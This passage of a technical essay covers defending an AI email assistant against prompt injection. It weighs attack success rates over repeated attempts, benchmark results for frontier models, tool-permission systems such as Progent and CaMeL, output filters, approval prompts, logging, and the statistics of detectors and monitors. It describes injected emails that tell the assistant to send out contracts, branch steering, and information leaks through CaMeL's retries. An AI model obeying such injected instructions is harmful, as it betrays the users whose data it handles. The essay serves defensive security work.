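The second explanation is that training examples cover too few strategies, a problem discussed in the previous section. To test this, the researchers added attacks generated by reinforcement learning to the training data for Qwen3-4B. The average ASR on unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an evolutionary search fell from 57.5% before training to 40.0% after it. On one unfamiliar family of attacks, however, the ASR rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The researchers conclude that the training failed to improve resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but the averages show that it did improve overall. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

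Their own defence, RETA, works much like PIPETTE and rewards the agent for checking that each action follows from the user's request alone. Adding this reasoning to ordinary supervised training cut the evolutionary search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5% and recovered about 5 points of the lost performance. The full method, which uses reinforcement learning, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

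Those averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts, with six attacks each tried on 40 cases. An attack that succeeded in 3 of 40 cases would count as below 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves, and the first outside test of MetaSecAlign found a higher success rate than the reported 2%. RETA is a promising answer to the first explanation, but it needs testing by people who want to break it.

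The reasoning may also be least useful where the risk is greatest. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the request alone doesn't determine any specific action, so the agent has to take its instructions from the list.

### What a low success rate means after many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

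$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$ and $k=100$, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing $p$ to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%.

We can compare this formula with measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models.

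| Model | One attempt | More attempts, measured | More attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the ASR every time, and by much more when there are many attempts, probably because some scenarios are harder than others. If Opus 4.5 were immune in 37% of scenarios and each attempt in the rest succeeded 7.5% of the time, the overall ASR would be about 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. These figures are very close to the measured results, but other explanations would fit three numbers equally well. For instance, the later attacks may have been too similar to the earlier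 ones to raise the ASR much.

The formula's result can also be too low, because it assumes that $p$ stays the same, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, as happened in the attack on DataSentinel. The result can be too high if a company blocks a sender after the first suspicious email, since this may reduce the chance of later success to almost nothing.

The expected number of successes in $k$ attempts is $kp$, where $p$ is the average chance per attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent. Someone who sends one email to 10,000 assistants, each with a 0.2% chance of obeying, can expect about 20 successes. These may come from unrelated companies or from companies that all use the assistant for the same vulnerable task.

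### Results for current frontier models

Anthropic tested Opus 5 for resistance to injection as part of its agentic safety evaluations. Schneier on Security quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, the lowest of any model in that comparison. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so that limit holds only for attacks like the ones in the test.

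The newest comparison is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For an agent that processes text from strangers, the choice of model may matter more than the choice of detector. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

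There is less evidence about OpenAI's newest models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's own robustness figure for GPT-6 Sol, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. This rate is not comparable with Gemini's 2.3%. If each attempt had a 2.87% chance of success, the formula above would give a 35% chance of success within 15 attempts, although the true figure would probably be lower.

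Developers' figures are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Meta tests its separate guardrails on the public AgentDojo tasks, where two of them together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, while Anthropic tests the model in particular products. Results for a single model can also vary widely with its environment. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but with a graphical interface the attacker succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. For the email assistant, the relevant figure would come from testing an agent that has a mailbox, file search and permission to send email.

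A buyer should also ask whether the attacker in a test could revise its attacks against the product on sale. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic mode that found an attack success rate of 0.00%. It reports that an independent researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

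Developers have started to automate this kind of testing. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer separate a good model from a better one. It used self-play to train a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models and find weaknesses before wider release. A company that buys one of these models still has to attack its own assistant, because the developer's testing didn't cover that company's tools, connectors or user requests.

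## Limiting what an unrecognised attack can do

Even the models that did best in these tests obeyed a few injections. A company should therefore plan for an email that its detector misses and its assistant obeys. The harm then depends on what the assistant can do with its tools, which ordinary code can limit without examining the email.

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he points out that 95% is a failing grade in web security. He quotes a stricter principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

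Suppose each attack aims at a particular tool call $g$. Let $w_g$ be the share of attacks that aim at $g$, and $o_g$ the chance that the agent attempts the call. Let $a_g$ be 1 if code outside the model permits the call and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_g w_g\,o_g\,a_g$$

A new disguise or language can raise $o_g$ but not $a_g$, so a limit on tool calls also works against wording nobody has seen before. But attackers can still change their goals. Suppose the agent obeys half of all injections, and 90% of attacks aim at a forbidden call. The ASR is then 5%, and perfectly persuasive wording would raise it only to 10%. If every attacker switched to a permitted call, the ASR would rise to 50% even if their wording became no more persuasive.

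To compare the mechanisms, suppose one of the morning's supplier emails tells the assistant to send the contracts folder to an outside address, and the model fully believes the instruction is legitimate.

### Removing tools

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. If the assistant only writes summaries, the company can leave out the tool for sending mail, so a malicious email can't make the assistant send the company's contracts to an attacker. The email can still corrupt the summary, for example by making it falsely report that the supplier has a new bank account.

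Most users also want an assistant that can reply to people. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which, before each task, a language model picks the necessary tools and removes the rest. This defence was less secure and less useful than their own system, because it can only make a tool fully available or remove it. An assistant given a sending tool to answer the supplier can also send the contracts to anyone.

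### Writing rules for each request

Progent restricts which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass to them. Its policy is a list of rules such as "allow sending mail if the recipient is this supplier". Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the rules that forbid calls, then those that allow them, and blocks the call if no rule matches. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any mail.

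If the user asked for a summary, the policy has no rule that allows sending mail, so the code blocks the injected call and returns an error with an instruction to continue the user's task. If the user asked the assistant to answer the supplier's question, the policy can allow mail only to the supplier's address, which also stops this attack.

A policy that only limits whom an assistant can email may not stop an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, because the supplier is a permitted recipient. The assistant could paste contracts into its reply unless the policy also restricts the text of the message or access to the folder that holds them.

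A fixed policy would also prevent some legitimate work. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says, and the email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack. The agent can't know that it needs Slack until it has read the email. Progent therefore lets a language model propose a new policy after a tool call. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

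$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for all possible values, checks this condition. Any change that doesn't meet it needs approval. An injected email may trick the model into proposing a rule that allows mail to the attacker, but the rule can't take effect unless somebody approves it.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%, and the rest of the improvement depended on a language model proposing sensible updates after reading untrusted text. The approval step contributed nothing to that result, because the researchers approved every proposal automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate was zero.

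### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further by preventing the model that chooses the actions from reading the email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, singled it out as promising after two and a half years of what he called alarmingly little progress.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a design in which a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an amount, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the extracted values as variables. Each variable has tags recording where its value came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows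 or denies the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a signed contract to the address in the supplier's latest email. The program finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends only that contract there. The injected passage may deceive the quarantined model, but it can't add a step that sends the whole folder. This protects the control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order.

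The passage could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned but send the contract to the attacker. The tags are meant to stop this kind of attack on the data flow. They show that the address came from an email and that its owner is not among the contract's permitted readers, so the policy can deny the call. But the supplier's real address also came from an email, so unless the company has a trusted record of it, the policy has to refuse both addresses or ask the user.

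### CaMeL's results

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers consider this outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

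AutoDojo's tests provide the best evidence that an attack's wording has little effect on CaMeL. The previous section gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, and these are Ma and colleagues' figures for the other four models.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL, fixed attack | ASR with CaMeL, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
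| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Adapting the attacks made almost no difference. All the attacks counted as successful came from the travel tasks, so some may be harmless quotations like the hotel review. The published totals don't show how many.

CaMeL greatly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, and other tests have found the same. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent and the paper's own system each completed 59. CaMeL was run through an adapter in this test, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

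Garby and colleagues measured how much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks comes from its policies. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's banking tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on lowered both figures to 37.5%. The policies stopped every attack in the 588 attacked runs that finished, but about a third of the planned runs did not finish.

With the policies off, only 5 of 622 finished runs ended in a successful attack. In two-thirds of the benchmark's task and attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so separating the planner from the email was enough to stop the attack. Doing without the policies would still be risky, because most of the benchmark's attacks try to give the agent a new task, while the policies mainly protect against false data in a task the user requested.

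In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. This gave the file's author control of the tools, even though the privileged model never read the file.

### Gaps in the tracking

A program can also leak information through which steps it runs. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. Anyone who later sees "yes" learns that the balance is not low. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL adds a secrecy tag only when the program changes the variable, so it treats the unchanged "yes" as public.

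They found a second leak in the code that retries a program after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, such as whether a number is above 5,000. One bit is usually tolerable, but CaMeL doesn't track what happens across retries, so a program could work out a four-digit PIN in about 14 attempts by halving the range each time. An outsider can't write CaMeL's program directly, so exploiting either leak would be harder than these examples suggest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, confirms that its version inherits the first leak.

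That paper also describes branch steering, which can happen even when the tracking works as designed. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice today if the email describes it as overdue, and otherwise to queue it for review. An attacker can trigger the payment by writing "overdue" in the email. Both actions are in the plan, so protecting the plan doesn't prevent this.

The more branches a plan contains, the more opportunities an attacker has. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The resulting plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. A language model's answer decided about 24 of the 40. CaMeL therefore suits an email assistant with a few well-defined tools much better than an agent that operates a desktop.

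### Checking what leaves the system

Code can also inspect the agent's output before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, reusing and rewriting the ones that worked best. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks.

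Any recognisable fragment of the system prompt counted as a leak. A defence had broken completely when a response scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which roughly means that it contained all three secrets. With no defence, this happened within the first 25 rounds. An input filter lasted 39 rounds, warnings in the system prompt 49, and markers around the user's message 84. Telling the model to give the system prompt priority lasted 247 rounds, and repeating the security rules after the user's message lasted 277. The two configurations that included an output filter, which blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in a reported 15,000 attacks. (The paper's counts don't agree, since it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would be 30,000.)

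The researchers conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but one result complicates this. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none leaked a complete secret in a form the test could recognise. The worst score was 0.1, and a single secret would have scored 0.3.

The filter's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both the filter and the scoring looked for exact pieces of the system prompt. The filter therefore blocked almost exactly what the test counted as a leak. A response that encoded the token or spelled it out letter by letter could have got past the filter without being counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check for disguised leaks.

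Known secrets are the easiest thing to filter, because the code only has to look for a short list of strings that should never appear in a response. Harmful use of a permitted tool leaves no such string. A payment to an attacker's account contains no secret, and whether sending an email with a contract attached is theft depends on what the user asked for, as in the earlier example of the forwarded invoice.

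For the email assistant, a filter could hold any outgoing message that contains text from the contracts folder. The filter would stop the injected email if the assistant attached the files unchanged, but perhaps not if the assistant paraphrased them first. It would also hold every contract the user wanted to send. For passwords and access tokens, a better solution, which the researchers also recommend, is to keep them in a separate service that the agent can call, so that the model never sees them.

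### Asking the user

When code can't determine whether an action is legitimate, the system can require the user's approval. For the injected email, an approval box would show that the assistant is about to send the contracts folder to an unfamiliar address. A user who had asked only for a summary would probably refuse, but one who had typed "deal with my inbox" might assume that a colleague had requested the files and approve the transfer.

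TechSpot notes that frequent confirmation requests could frustrate CaMeL's users. Users who approve requests all day may also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If a user gets 20 requests a day and one in 5,000 comes from an attack, they will see an attack about once every 250 working days. There is little data on how carefully people read requests after approving thousands of them.

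Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of zero with manual review, but they assumed a user with strong security awareness. In their tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. This is encouraging, but the number of requests an office's staff would see each day also depends on how many updates there are.

Approval helps most when it is rare and the approval box shows the facts needed for a decision. For a payment, the box could show that the account number came from today's email and differs from the one used last month. CaMeL's provenance tags could supply the first fact, and the company's payment records could supply the second. The attacker must also be unable to control the box, which was not true of the browser extension that accepted forged clicks.

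### When the user's request or the tools don't fit the policy

All these limits work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Progent and some similar defences resisted attacks even on AutoDojo's vague requests, but Ma and colleagues explain that on many of these tasks the defences allowed only tools that read data. This keeps attackers from changing anything, but it also prevents the agent from doing most tasks on a to-do list.

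A policy can also become outdated when a tool changes. If the policy blocks everything without a matching rule, a new tool is safe but unusable until somebody writes a rule for it. Keeping an old rule after a tool changes can be more dangerous. Suppose the company lets the assistant use a document search freely because it only reads, and the publisher then adds an option to share the results by link. The old rule may now let an attacker use the assistant to share those results. Since connectors can change within weeks, the company should tie each rule to a particular version of a tool and review it before allowing a new version.

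The people who supply tools may also be attackers. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only what the tools return. But the model that writes the first policy also reads the tools' descriptions, which the publisher of an outside connector can rewrite. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

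Writing such rules takes work, especially for CaMeL. Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tools. They cite an earlier evaluation in which CaMeL had an ASR of zero on that benchmark but completed no tasks. A policy can also limit only the tool calls it is applied to. If Progent runs as a separate proxy, it doesn't check tools built into the agent that bypass the proxy.

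### Why keep a detector

Detectors can catch some attacks that these limits permit. Progent doesn't try to stop an email that only corrupts a summary, or one that persuades the agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. A detector may recognise the wording of such an email, particularly if the attacker copied it from a published attack. It can also stop some hostile emails before they lead to an approval request, so the user has fewer decisions to make.

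Training the model to resist injections also combines well with limits on its tools. Adding Progent, which enforces such limits, cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

The benefit of adding a detector is harder to predict. Suppose that, of the attacks the agent would obey, the detector misses 30% and the policy permits 2%. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 0.6% of these attacks get past both. But an altered invoice can look like ordinary mail to the detector and ask for a payment that the policy allows. If all the permitted attacks are like that, the detector misses every one, and 2% still get through. A company should therefore measure the two defences together, and also test the detector on attacks that the policy would permit.

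## Monitoring a live agent for new attacks

When an email gets past both the detector and the limits on tools, the company can notice the attack only through some other sign, and can investigate it only if it kept a record of what the assistant read and did. David C advises working out in advance what an attacker would want from the system and what normal use looks like, then logging enough to recognise suspicious activity.

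### What to record

He says that may include the model's full input and output and every tool and API call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and recommends that companies make tampering with the log detectable. A useful record for the email assistant would contain the following.

| What to record | What it helps an investigator find out |
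|---|---|
| Each piece of content the assistant read, and its source | Which email carried the attack, and who else received it |
| The user's request | Whether the user had authorised the action |
| Every tool call with its arguments and result, including failed calls | What the attacker obtained, and what they tried first |
| Detector scores, including those of items that passed | Whether another threshold would have caught the attack |
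| Refusals, approvals and the user's corrections | Whether the model or the user noticed something the detector missed |
| Versions of the model, detector, tools and policies | Whether the attack depends on a recent change |

Attackers usually have to refine an attack, as David C points out, so a run of failed calls may reveal the attack before it works.

Each log entry needs identifiers that connect it to the others. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links a tool call to its session, the agent's plan, the permission it used and the version of the policy that allowed it. To protect private data, the paper suggests storing the arguments and outputs only as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. A hash can show that a saved copy is unchanged, but nobody can search hashes for a reworded attack, because changing one character changes the whole hash.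 A company that keeps only hashes therefore can't search last month's mail for a newly discovered technique. Keeping the full text, however, puts private data at risk.

The log also has to record what the agent did, because running the agent again may not reproduce it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the step where the agent first read an injection, then let it continue from there several times. When the models reasoned before acting, two runs of the same task agreed in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. So if an investigator replays a suspicious email once and nothing happens, the email may still be harmful.

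### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a vendor runs the email assistant for many companies, and it processes 2 million emails, documents and tool results a day. Twenty of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% raises $0.95\times20=19$ true alarms and $0.001\times1{,}999{,}980\approx2{,}000$ false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{19}{19+2000}\approx0.9\%$$

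Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate has to be. In this example, half the alarms would be real only if that rate fell to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 benign items. Catching all twenty attacks instead of nineteen would make almost no difference to the share of alarms that are real.

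Published tests of injection detectors don't come close to measuring such a rate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. To get text that was certain to be benign, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model, then planted published attacks in the results. The table shows the share of attacks that six of the detectors caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign items. The last column gives the false positive rate (FPR) at each detector's default threshold. BIPIA is an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

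| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | Default FPR, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |

A detector that catches 82% of attacks at an FPR of 1% would give the vendor about 16 true alarms and 20,000 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 benign results from AgentDojo at its default threshold, but it flagged 0.7% of the benign results from τ-bench. Even zero false alarms in 339 results is consistent with a true FPR of almost 1%. To show with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 benign results with no false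 alarms, but Liu's largest set of benign tool results has 1,533.

The table also shows that a detector's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. PIGuard, whose published training data include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, came first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs trained on none of the three benchmarks, as far as Liu could find, but it did train on documents and tool results with planted instructions. False positive rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, and a company can measure them on its own tool results without collecting any attacks. It should count interrupted tasks as well as flagged results, because one task involves several results. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30% of the benign AgentDojo results, which would have interrupted 69% of tasks.

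A second check on the alarms can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the detector. Liu also had general-purpose models judge each tool result in light of the user's request. One, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 57% of the AgentDojo attacks at an FPR of 1%. If the vendor ran this judge on its 2,019 alarms, and the judge's errors were independent of the detector's, about 20 false alarms and 11 true ones would remain. About a third of the remaining alarms would be real, but the vendor would have discarded eight attacks that its detector had caught.

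In practice, detectors' errors will overlap, because some benign text looks like an attack to any detector. Shire and Kim (2026, *PIDS-Bench*) trained a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of a set of benign prompts on security-related subjects. An IT department's mail could cause similar false alarms. Judges can also do much worse on new material. Liang and colleagues found that standard judges caught every attack on AgentDojo without a false alarm, but only 50.0% and 63.2% of attacks on two harder benchmarks.

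### Shifts in the inputs or the scores

A monitor can check whether today's items as a group differ from last month's, instead of labelling items one by one. It could compare their languages, lengths, file types or detector scores. This needs no examples of the new attack, and it could reveal a large campaign that uses an unusual format.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare two sets of scores. Let $F(s)$ be the share of $n$ old items that score $s$ or less, and $G(s)$ the same share of $m$ new items. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

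$$K=\max_s|F(s)-G(s)|$$

If nothing has changed, $K$ exceeds $1.63\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$ in only about 1% of tests. With 10,000 items in each sample, this threshold is 0.023. If 90% of last month's items scored below 0.1 but only 85% of today's do, $K$ is at least 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm.

The cause is probably harmless, such as a connector changing the layout of its results. Liu tested the effect of layout by stripping the field names from AgentDojo's results, leaving only the values. PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about the same share of attacks. A routine software update could therefore shift the scores even if the content stays the same.

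Rare attacks have almost no effect on $K$. If attacks make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the new items and nothing else has changed, they can shift the true gap between the distributions by at most $\varepsilon$. With 20 attacks among 2 million items, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001. For the test's limit to fall that low, each sample would need about 53 billion items, which is 73 years of the vendor's traffic. This calculation also assumes that the attacks score differently from ordinary mail, but Biswas found detectors missing attacks whose scores were close to zero.

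A monitor raises fewer false alarms when it compares each response with a baseline from similar inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that learned the normal statistics of a model's responses and looked for deviations caused by injection. Its AUC was a fairly good 0.82 in a first test, but its false positive rate was 92% on realistically varied inputs. Comparing each response only with the baseline for the same test prompt cut that rate to 30%. The email assistant would need a separate baseline for each connector or type of task. But more baselines mean more tests, and 500 tests a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would still produce about five false alarms a day.

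For a slow rise in a single count, such as the number of tool calls that a policy blocks, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) is more sensitive. If $x_t$ is the count on day $t$ and $\mu$ its normal average, the monitor calculates

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps small, ordinary variations from building up. Suppose policies normally block 20 calls a day, and the vendor sets $k=3$ and $h=20$. Each day then adds the number of blocked calls above 23, or subtracts the shortfall.

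| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 19 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 21 |

The alarm comes on day 8, though no single day stands out. If the blocked calls are independent events, their standard deviation is about 4.5 a day, so a rule that triggers only at three standard deviations above average would ignore any count up to 33. A higher threshold $h$ gives fewer false alarms but delays the true ones. After an alarm, someone still has to find out whether an attacker is testing attacks or a connector has renamed a tool and made the policy outdated. An attack that works on the first try isn't counted, because the count includes only blocked calls.

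### Actions that do not follow from the request

The base rate of attacks is higher if the monitor checks the assistant's actions instead of everything the assistant reads, because the assistant reads far more than it acts on. If the vendor's 2 million daily items lead to 20,000 outgoing emails and file changes, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 20 false alarms a day instead of 2,000.

One method traces where the arguments of each tool call came from, as CaMeL's tags do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats this as a central part of recording tool use. Code can easily find that an address appears only in a supplier's email, but tracing an argument that the model has paraphrased or calculated from several documents is much harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes another method, which compares the order of tool calls, their arguments and the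 files they open with a learned baseline. A search of the contracts folder followed by an email to a new address might be unusual for one user but routine for another.

A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. To find out how much this could add, Jia and colleagues split the variance in whether an agent obeyed an injection into two parts: the part that depended on the situation in which the agent read the injection, and the part that appeared only when they reran the same situation. For Qwen3-8B, the situation accounted for 91% of the variance when the model did not reason first and 62% when it did. The other 38% appeared only across reruns, so no monitor that reads only the email and the request can predict it.

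Reading the reasoning helped only if the monitor was a strong model. The researchers estimated the best possible prediction from part of the reasoning. Monitors built on cheaper models fell significantly short of it in all 15 comparisons, and stronger ones in 3 of 18. The researchers gave these monitors the planted instruction, an advantage a live monitor wouldn't have. Another monitor simulated the agent's next actions four times and had them examined by a judge that wasn't told which instruction was planted. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never fell significantly short. This is promising, but simulating every risky step four times takes a lot of computing. The study measured how well the monitors ranked runs by risk, so the vendor can't use it to work out how many attacks they would catch at an FPR of 0.1%.

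Like limits on tool calls, these checks can miss a corrupted summary or a false account number on an invoice the user wants paid. The monitor in *Grading the Graders* caught 60% of cases in which the model carried out an injected instruction but left no trace in its output. That monitor read only the output text, and a log of tool calls would reveal some of the cases it missed.

### Harmful outcomes, decoys and clusters

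Some attacks are noticed only by their effects. A supplier reports a missing payment, a user deletes a memory they never asked the assistant to save, or a stranger replies to an email the user didn't send. These signs don't depend on how the attacker worded the email, so they can reveal a new technique. But they come late, and someone whose contracts have been copied may never find out. A company can sometimes see the effect sooner by trying a suspicious email on an isolated copy of the assistant.

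Decoys can provide a clear sign of data theft. The company puts a fake contract in the contracts folder, with an invented client name and a password that opens nothing useful. No real task needs either, so if the name or password appears in an outgoing message, or someone tries to log in with the password, data theft is the probable cause. Opening the file shouldn't set off the alarm, since the assistant may open it during an ordinary search of the folder.

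Suppose 4 of the 200 files in the folder are decoys. An attacker who takes the whole folder always takes a decoy. One who takes 20 files at random takes at least one decoy with probability

$$1-\frac{180\times179\times178\times177}{200\times199\times198\times197}\approx35\%$$

and one who takes a single random file does so 2% of the time. An attacker who asks for a named supplier's contract will never touch a decoy. Nor will one who changes an invoice or plants a false memory. The alarm can also be false, for example when a user asks the assistant to send the whole folder to the company's lawyers.

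Clusters of similar events can expose a campaign that looks harmless in any one mailbox. The vendor might notice that 40 customers received nearly the same passage within an hour, or that assistants at ten unrelated companies all sent files to the same new address. The address is the better clue because a language model can reword an email 40 times in seconds, but the attacker still needs somewhere to receive the files. Newsletters and popular file-sharing services also form clusters, so the vendor has to exclude the common ones. An email sent to one chosen victim forms no cluster, and a company that can see only its own mail will miss most campaigns that target many companies.

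### Reading a sample by hand

A company might hope to find what its detector missed by having people read a random sample. If a share $p$ of items are attacks, the chance that $n$ random items contain none is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the reviewers need a clean sample large enough to make this chance at most 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

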